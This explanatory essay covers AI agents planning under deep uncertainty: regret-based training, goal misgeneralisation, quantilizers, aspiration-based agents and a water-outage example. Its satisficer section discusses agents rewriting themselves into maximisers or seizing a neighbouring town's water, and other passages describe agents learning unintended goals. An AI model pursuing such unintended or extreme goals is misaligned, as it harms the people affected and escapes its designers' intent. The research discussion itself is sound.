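These approaches were tested on an agent that has to find its way around blocks to a goal. Blocks placed at random rarely form anything like a maze. A maximin adversary can wall off the goal, leaving the agent nothing to learn. Regret avoids this problem because no agent can reach a walled-off goal, so failing to reach it involves no regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is low in environments that are too easy or impossible, and highest in those that are hard but solvable.

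PAIRED trains three neural networks together: the agent that the developers want (the protagonist), a second agent (the antagonist) and an adversary that builds mazes. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary places the starting point, the goal and the blocks.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
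4. The adversary and the antagonist receive a reward for high regret, and the protagonist receives one for low regret.

If the antagonist's best score is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.2, the estimated regret is 0.7. If the goal is walled off, both agents score zero, and so does the adversary. When faster solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

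Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist will follow a minimax regret policy if training reaches a point where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. Training may never reach that point. The regret estimate also uses the antagonist in place of the best possible policy, so it is zero for any solvable maze that both agents fail.

In two hard test mazes, PAIRED's regret-based training produced better results than the alternatives, but its agents still failed most of the time. In Labyrinth, a maze designed by a person, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 percent of attempts, compared with 10 percent for agents trained against a maximin adversary and zero for those trained on random mazes. In the other maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 percent of attempts and the others in none.

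Minimax regret is also easier to apply in a maze than in water planning. An agent can look around the maze, so a single policy could in principle solve every maze that has a solution. The utility can't observe the climate of 2060 before it builds, so each of its plans has some regret in at least one future. An adversary that chose the climate to maximise regret would only teach an agent to build the reservoir, which the minimax regret rule already recommends.

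### Whether it prevents agents from learning the wrong goal

An agent can be skilful in a new situation and still pursue a goal that its designers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether regret-based training reduces this problem. In one environment, a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of the maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

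Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets about 99 percent of the possible reward. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it can stop at any policy within two percentage points of the best, it may stop at this one. The mouse will then fail in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that chose mazes to maximize the mouse's regret would keep showing it those mazes.

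Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both points. An agent trained for expected reward can end up with the wrong goal if the share of situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour is no larger than the training's margin of error. But if an agent can see which situation it is in and its policy is within a small margin of minimax regret, its expected reward will be within that margin of the best possible, whatever the mix of situations.

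They then varied the share of revealing levels in three simple games from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With domain randomisation, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10 percent of levels were revealing, and in the third until about 1 percent were. In the game with cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1 percent. The strongest method made new levels by editing existing ones, and calculated the exact regret by using an algorithm to solve each level. It worked well in every game, even at the lowest share tested.

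Developers rarely have an algorithm that can solve every level. When the same method had to estimate regret from the best score so far, it did worse than domain randomisation in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. Agents seldom scored highly by chance in that game's revealing levels, so the method underestimated regret there.

Other studies found similar weaknesses in regret estimates. *No Regrets* (2024) reports that common estimates follow an agent's success rate instead of its regret, so agents spend much of their training on levels that teach them little. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route. Few random mazes require the key, and existing estimates tend to miss the ones that do. The paper's new estimate, which outperformed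 the older ones, is high when the agent's prospects looked better at some point than they turned out to be. To avoid rewarding impossible mazes, the method gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved, which also excludes solvable mazes that the agent can't solve yet.

Even calculating regret exactly would not help with situations that the simulator can't produce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train the agent in revealing situations and reward it correctly there. When their training set contained no revealing levels, regret-based training worked only if the edits could create some. Regret-based training can therefore make a rare future common in training, but, like the ensemble in Robust Decision Making, it is limited to futures that its simulator can generate.

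### Quantilizers

Maximizing expected value can also go wrong when the agent's score leaves out something important. *New paper* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI safety, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer for such cases. It starts from a base distribution, which describes how often a trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent of the distribution.

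Suppose a trusted base distribution contains 10,000 equally likely trading plans, and the most profitable one would cause a crash. A maximiser always chooses that plan, while a random draw from the distribution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the most profitable 10 percent, or 1,000 plans, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a crash. If it picks from the top 1 percent, the chance is 1 in 100. In general, a quantilizer that uses the top fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random draw from the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

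This guarantee is valuable because designers don't have to list the dangers in advance. The forum post *explained simply quantilizers* notes that they can adjust the percentage to make the agent more effective or less risky. But the risk grows with repeated choices. Over 1,000 independent choices, the quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one crash, compared with about 10 percent for the trusted source.

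Quantilizers also pose practical difficulties. A natural way to build one is to sample from a generative model, which learns to produce actions like those in its training data. An agent would need about 100 samples to find one in the top 1 percent. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that this takes a lot of computation and is little safer than using an equally powerful generative model. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply in a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation.

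A quantilizer also does little to solve missing probabilities, because it still ranks actions by expected utility. Its base distribution helps least in new situations. Operators at a water company who have only dealt with power cuts lasting a few hours will usually keep the water running normally. A base distribution built from their past responses may give very little probability to rationing from the first hour, although a week-long outage could require it.

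### Aspiration-based agents

Aspiration-based agents fulfil constraints instead of maximising an objective, according to *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, a post from the SatisfIA project. In the simplest version, set out in *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, the agent makes the expected value of some quantity equal a target.

Suppose an agent is asked to deliver an expected total of 100 units of water over two days and can pump either 40 or 80 units a day. It works out which totals it can reach from each point. If it pumps 80 units on the first day, the total will be at least 120. If it pumps 40, it needs an expected 60 on the second day, which it can get by tossing a fair coin to choose between 40 and 80. At each step, the agent carries forward a target that it can still meet.

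*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. The user specifies an aspiration set, a region of acceptable expected totals. The set might allow any mix of apples and oranges that comes to 10 pieces and costs no more than €1 each. The agent never combines fruit and money into a single score. To keep the calculation manageable, it compares a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities, and aims only for totals it can reach by mixing them. Many policies usually satisfy the constraints, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose a cautious one.

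The guarantee covers only expected totals. A plan with an equal chance of delivering no water and 200 units also has an expected total of 100, but it would leave the town with nothing to drink half the time. The algorithm avoids maximising, but it still needs a model with known probabilities for the outcomes of each action. A designer facing deep uncertainty could require expected totals to stay within the aspiration set under every distribution in a credal set, but the guarantee from Dima and colleagues doesn't cover that case.

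### Why a satisficer may still go to extremes

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a performance threshold doesn't make an agent modest, even though the agent can stop once it has done enough. He considers a satisficer, an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. A maximiser with the same goal would produce at least as much expected utility as the satisficer would. If the satisficer can rewrite its own code, the easiest way to reach its threshold may therefore be to turn itself into a maximiser. Commenters on the post point out that it could also build a maximiser and leave it running.

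One commenter replies that an agent which can already reach its threshold has no reason to turn itself into a maximiser, but it has no reason to avoid doing so either, because both options are good enough. Another commenter gives an example in which the agent does have a reason to change. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips. A game show gives her 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, it offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is only 8.5, whereas a maximiser would wait for the 10 and expect 9. She can avoid rewriting herself by choosing her whole strategy before the toss, but the only strategy that reaches her threshold is the maximiser's.

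The effect of a threshold depends on whether it applies to expected value or to each outcome. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, so it passes an expected-value threshold of 9 although it will almost certainly produce nothing. If the designer instead caps the value of every outcome at 9 paperclips before averaging, the gamble is worth almost nothing and the agent prefers a reliable 9. But this agent still maximises expected capped value, so it may keep using resources to raise its chance of having 9 paperclips from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, for instance by counting them over and over.

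Robust satisficing has a similar weakness, because it picks the plan that is good enough in the widest range of futures. This does little harm when people have drawn up a short list of acceptable plans, such as the utility's three. But an agent that invents its own plans might find that it can meet the threshold in the last 1 percent of futures by taking a neighbouring town's water, and robust satisficing would rank that plan first because it succeeds in the most futures.

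Designers can reduce this risk by letting the agent stop once its plan succeeds in, say, 95 percent of futures, and by capping its spending and water use. An aspiration set can include these caps, and a helper that maximised the water supply would then break them. The caps protect only what somebody thought to measure. The quantilizer's guarantee covers unmeasured harm, but it depends on a safe base distribution.

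### The Knightian blindspot

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning leaves out the kind of uncertainty that Knight thought nobody could measure. They want agents that succeed, or at least fail gracefully, in situations nobody could foresee, and they blame the lack of such agents on several common assumptions.

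Most methods assume that the world after training will resemble the training environment. Discounting makes distant results almost irrelevant. With a discount factor of 0.9, a disaster 100 steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its full weight. Training also usually treats each episode as separate, so a robot may learn to finish slightly faster by wearing out its motors. Developers train a single policy but may deploy many copies of it, so hundreds of self-driving cars may all fail in the same rare weather.

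Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues argue that someone still has to specify how the environment might vary. They call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train" and contrast it with evolution, which keeps producing varied organisms and discards those that can't cope. Zebra mussels from Europe, for instance, thrived in the Great Lakes without preparation.

The comparison makes evolution look more successful than it is, because it counts a species that thrived in a new place and leaves out those that arrived and died. Evolution also achieves robustness through failure on a huge scale, and a water utility can't let nine towns run dry to find out which policy works in the tenth. The utility could test varied policies in a simulation, but then somebody would again have to anticipate the futures. Parts of the lesson still apply. Neighbouring towns could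 avoid relying on copies of one agent, and a planner can keep a reserve for no particular purpose, as an aeroplane carries spare fuel.

The success of language models is the best evidence against the argument. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that very broad training data produces useful behaviour in many situations, and that this data includes writing about uncertainty. Some of their evidence is also out of date, such as the point that small errors tend to ruin long tasks. Agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An event can also be new to the people using an agent but already covered in the agent's training data. For example, a utility that has never lost power for a week could use a language model trained on accounts of week-long outages elsewhere.

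*GRADUS* (2026) prepares language-model agents in advance for the ways an environment's rules, such as those of an airline's booking and refund system, affect one another. It analyzes these interactions and builds practice tasks of graded difficulty from combinations of the rules. Other systems that generate practice tasks often keep only the ones a model can already solve, which makes the training too easy. Training on the GRADUS tasks raised a mid-sized model's score from 59 to 89 percent on one test of agents that use tools, and from 47 to 83 percent on another.

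But those tasks come from a fixed set of rules. An agent might learn every combination of an airline's refund rules and still fail if a volcanic eruption closed every airport for a month. To test the claim about unforeseeable events, researchers would have to keep a whole kind of event out of training, then measure how badly agents fail as well as how often. Lehman and colleagues are right that the formal guarantees of reinforcement learning hold only when its assumptions do, but that doesn't settle how well a broadly trained agent will perform when those assumptions are false.

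### How language-model agents handle uncertainty

When a planner is built on a language model, the model may give a different answer each time and the environment may respond unpredictably. Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PlanU*, argue that most earlier methods deal only with variation in the model's answers. PlanU uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences, tries some of them and uses the results to decide where to search next. For each point in the tree, it records quantiles, which describe the spread of possible rewards as well as their average. It also favours branches whose value is still uncertain.

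If one action always earns 50 points and another earns either 0 or 100 with equal probability, their averages are the same. The quantiles show that the second action falls below a threshold of 40 half the time. Deng and colleagues found the method effective on reasoning tasks in unpredictable environments. It can learn the spread of outcomes only by sampling them, so it suits risk better than deep uncertainty.

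*From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for agents that work alongside others they can't fully observe. Such an agent's reasoning often contains scattered assumptions, for example that a missing cup is in the kitchen or that a partner has already gone to fetch it. The planner gathers these into a decision tree in which each fork is an assumption and each path ends in an action. It scores each path by how likely the scenario is, how much the action would help and how much effort it would take. On two benchmarks and with three language models, it completed more tasks than agents that rely on frequent messages to each other.

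This is expected-value reasoning on a best guess, which seems reasonable for finding a cup. For a decision about 2060, the tree may be more useful than the likelihoods, so an agent could drop the likelihoods, look for an action that is good enough along most paths, and report which assumptions would make that action fail. This would resemble scenario discovery, though how good the result is would depend on which assumptions the model thought of.

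Designers also need to know how an agent treats unknown odds. They could offer it Ellsberg's four bets, in which a preference for both Red and Not-Red shows caution about unknown probabilities. A language model's training data probably includes the urn problem, so they should disguise it, for example as a choice between suppliers, and vary the wording. They should also watch what the agent does with a real budget, because its answers to hypothetical questions may not match its behaviour.

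In *Leveraging Structural Uncertainty for Decision Making*, Liu (2026) uses a language model's internal activity to calculate the probability that an agent has carried out a task correctly. The probabilities are calibrated, so about 80 percent of the tasks given a probability of 80 percent turn out to be correct. They can help a supervisor decide which routine work to check, but in an unprecedented situation there are no similar past tasks to show whether the calibration still holds. Liu also describes a controller that performs almost optimally when its forecasts are accurate and limits the damage when they are wrong, which is closer to what a planner needs under deep uncertainty.

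Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warned that organisations were using language models for hard strategic decisions with little evidence that the models were good at them. Models have improved greatly since then, but part of the warning applies however capable they are. People can't easily spot mistakes in a plan for 2060, so they may come to trust and rely on the agent more and check it less. If many organisations use the same model, they may also make the same mistake. Pilditch recommends using research on deep uncertainty to help adapt prompts and performance measures to the type of problem.

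### Which steps of Robust Decision Making an agent can do

In *LLM-assisted initial problem conceptualization in decision-making under deep uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2025) tried using a language model for the first step of such an analysis. Someone affected by the decision describes the problem in ordinary language. The model helps them identify the uncertainties, options and measures, suggests other ways of seeing the problem, and writes a simulation in Python. Pei and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT-5 on the polluted lake and on a simplified electricity market. After people had checked and corrected the programs over a few rounds, the programs ran and their logic was right, though other models did slightly worse.

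The lake is a standard problem, and ChatGPT-5 may have seen its published code in training. The electricity market is a better test because earlier studies modelled it in different ways. Neither shows whether a language model can identify what is missing from a problem that nobody has modelled.

Once the problem is in code, an agent can do much of the remaining work of Robust Decision Making. The division of labour looks roughly like this:

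| Step | What an agent can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| List the uncertainties | Suggest factors and possible surprises | Which futures are plausible enough to plan for |
| List the options | Invent and vary plans | Which plans are off limits |
| Build the model | Write and debug the simulation | Whether it describes the real system |
| Set the measures | Show results for many thresholds | What is good enough, and for whom |
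| Find the failures | Run the ensemble and PRIM | Whether the failures are worth guarding against |
| Revise the plan | Redesign it and test it again | Which trade-off to accept |

An agent can write a thousand futures for a reservoir in a few minutes, but 700 of them may be variations on a drought. It is therefore safer to use the agent to find ways the reservoir could fail than to count how often it fails across those futures. A single realistic future in which the reservoir fails is worth knowing about, however many others the agent wrote. People who know the system have to judge whether a future is realistic, and the agent can help by explaining what would have to happen first.

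An agent can look up a threshold that has a physical basis, such as the one for Lake Powell. Other thresholds depend on what people will tolerate. An agent could estimate this from past decisions, but those may mostly reflect the interests of whoever had the most influence. It can instead ask several groups for their thresholds and run the analysis with each. If farmers, householders and factory owners would all choose the same plan under their own thresholds, they don't need to agree on a threshold. If they would choose different plans, more computing won't settle whose threshold should count.

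### An outage longer than any on record

Suppose the utility asks an agent to plan for a power cut longer than the town has ever had. The longest so far lasted nine hours. The town normally uses 100 units of water a day. Its tanks hold 60 units, and the generators have enough fuel to pump another 120. A restricted supply for homes and hospitals takes 45 units a day, and an essential supply for hospitals and drinking water takes 20. The agent compares four plans, with these invented figures:

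| Plan | Time until the water runs out | Shortfall if power returns after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Normal supply | 1.8 days | 0 |
| Restricted supply | 4 days | 27.5 units |
| Restricted for one day, then essential | 7.75 days | 27.5 units |
| Essential supply | 9 days | 40 units |

An agent trained only on short outages might choose the normal supply. For nine hours, the same choices keep the taps running and keep people safe, so the agent would never have learned to distinguish the two goals. Regret-based training could teach it the difference if the simulator included longer outages.

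The agent can see without probabilities that each plan in the table lasts longer than the one above it. But it can't tell from this how much hardship the town should accept in a short outage to be safe in a long one. An adaptive plan reduces this conflict by starting with the restricted supply and switching to the essential supply later. If the water must last seven days, the agent can wait about 38 hours before it switches. If it must last eight days, the agent can wait only 19 hours, half as long. The agent can't tell from the town's records whether to plan for seven days or eight. If the range of futures extends to ten days, every plan fails, and the agent should say so instead of choosing the plan that fails last.

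The model may also leave something out. The agent might assume that a tanker will bring more fuel on the third day, although the depot can't load the tanker without electricity. Several agents built on the same language model could all make this mistake. An engineer who has worked through a long outage might spot it at once.

The agent should hand the decision back when the choice depends on a judgment that nobody has given it, such as whether a dialysis clinic counts as essential, or when no plan meets the threshold. It should also do so if the tanks are emptying faster than in any of its simulations, because its model is then probably wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to ask an expert. Under deep uncertainty, the agent may be unable to calculate how much an answer would help, but it can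 check whether any plausible answer would change its next action. If the restricted supply is the right first step whether the outage lasts two days or seven, the agent can start it and ask about the later steps.

The agent can make the question easier to answer by giving officials a threshold. Suppose they think a hospital without water would be 50 times as bad as a needless day on the essential supply. The agent can then tell them that switching makes sense if they see more than about a 2 percent chance that it will prevent such a failure. They still have to estimate that ratio and judge the chance, but they no longer need to forecast how long the outage will last.

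The water supply keeps shrinking after an agent hands the decision back. Lehman and colleagues use the example of an unfamiliar mushroom, which an agent can safely leave uneaten. An outage offers no equally safe option, because every hour of normal supply uses up five hours of essential supply. Restricting the supply while waiting for an answer uses up only 2.25 hours, but lower pressure can let dirty water into the pipes. The utility should therefore decide in advance what the agent may do while it waits, and for how long, since a long power cut may also cut off the phones.
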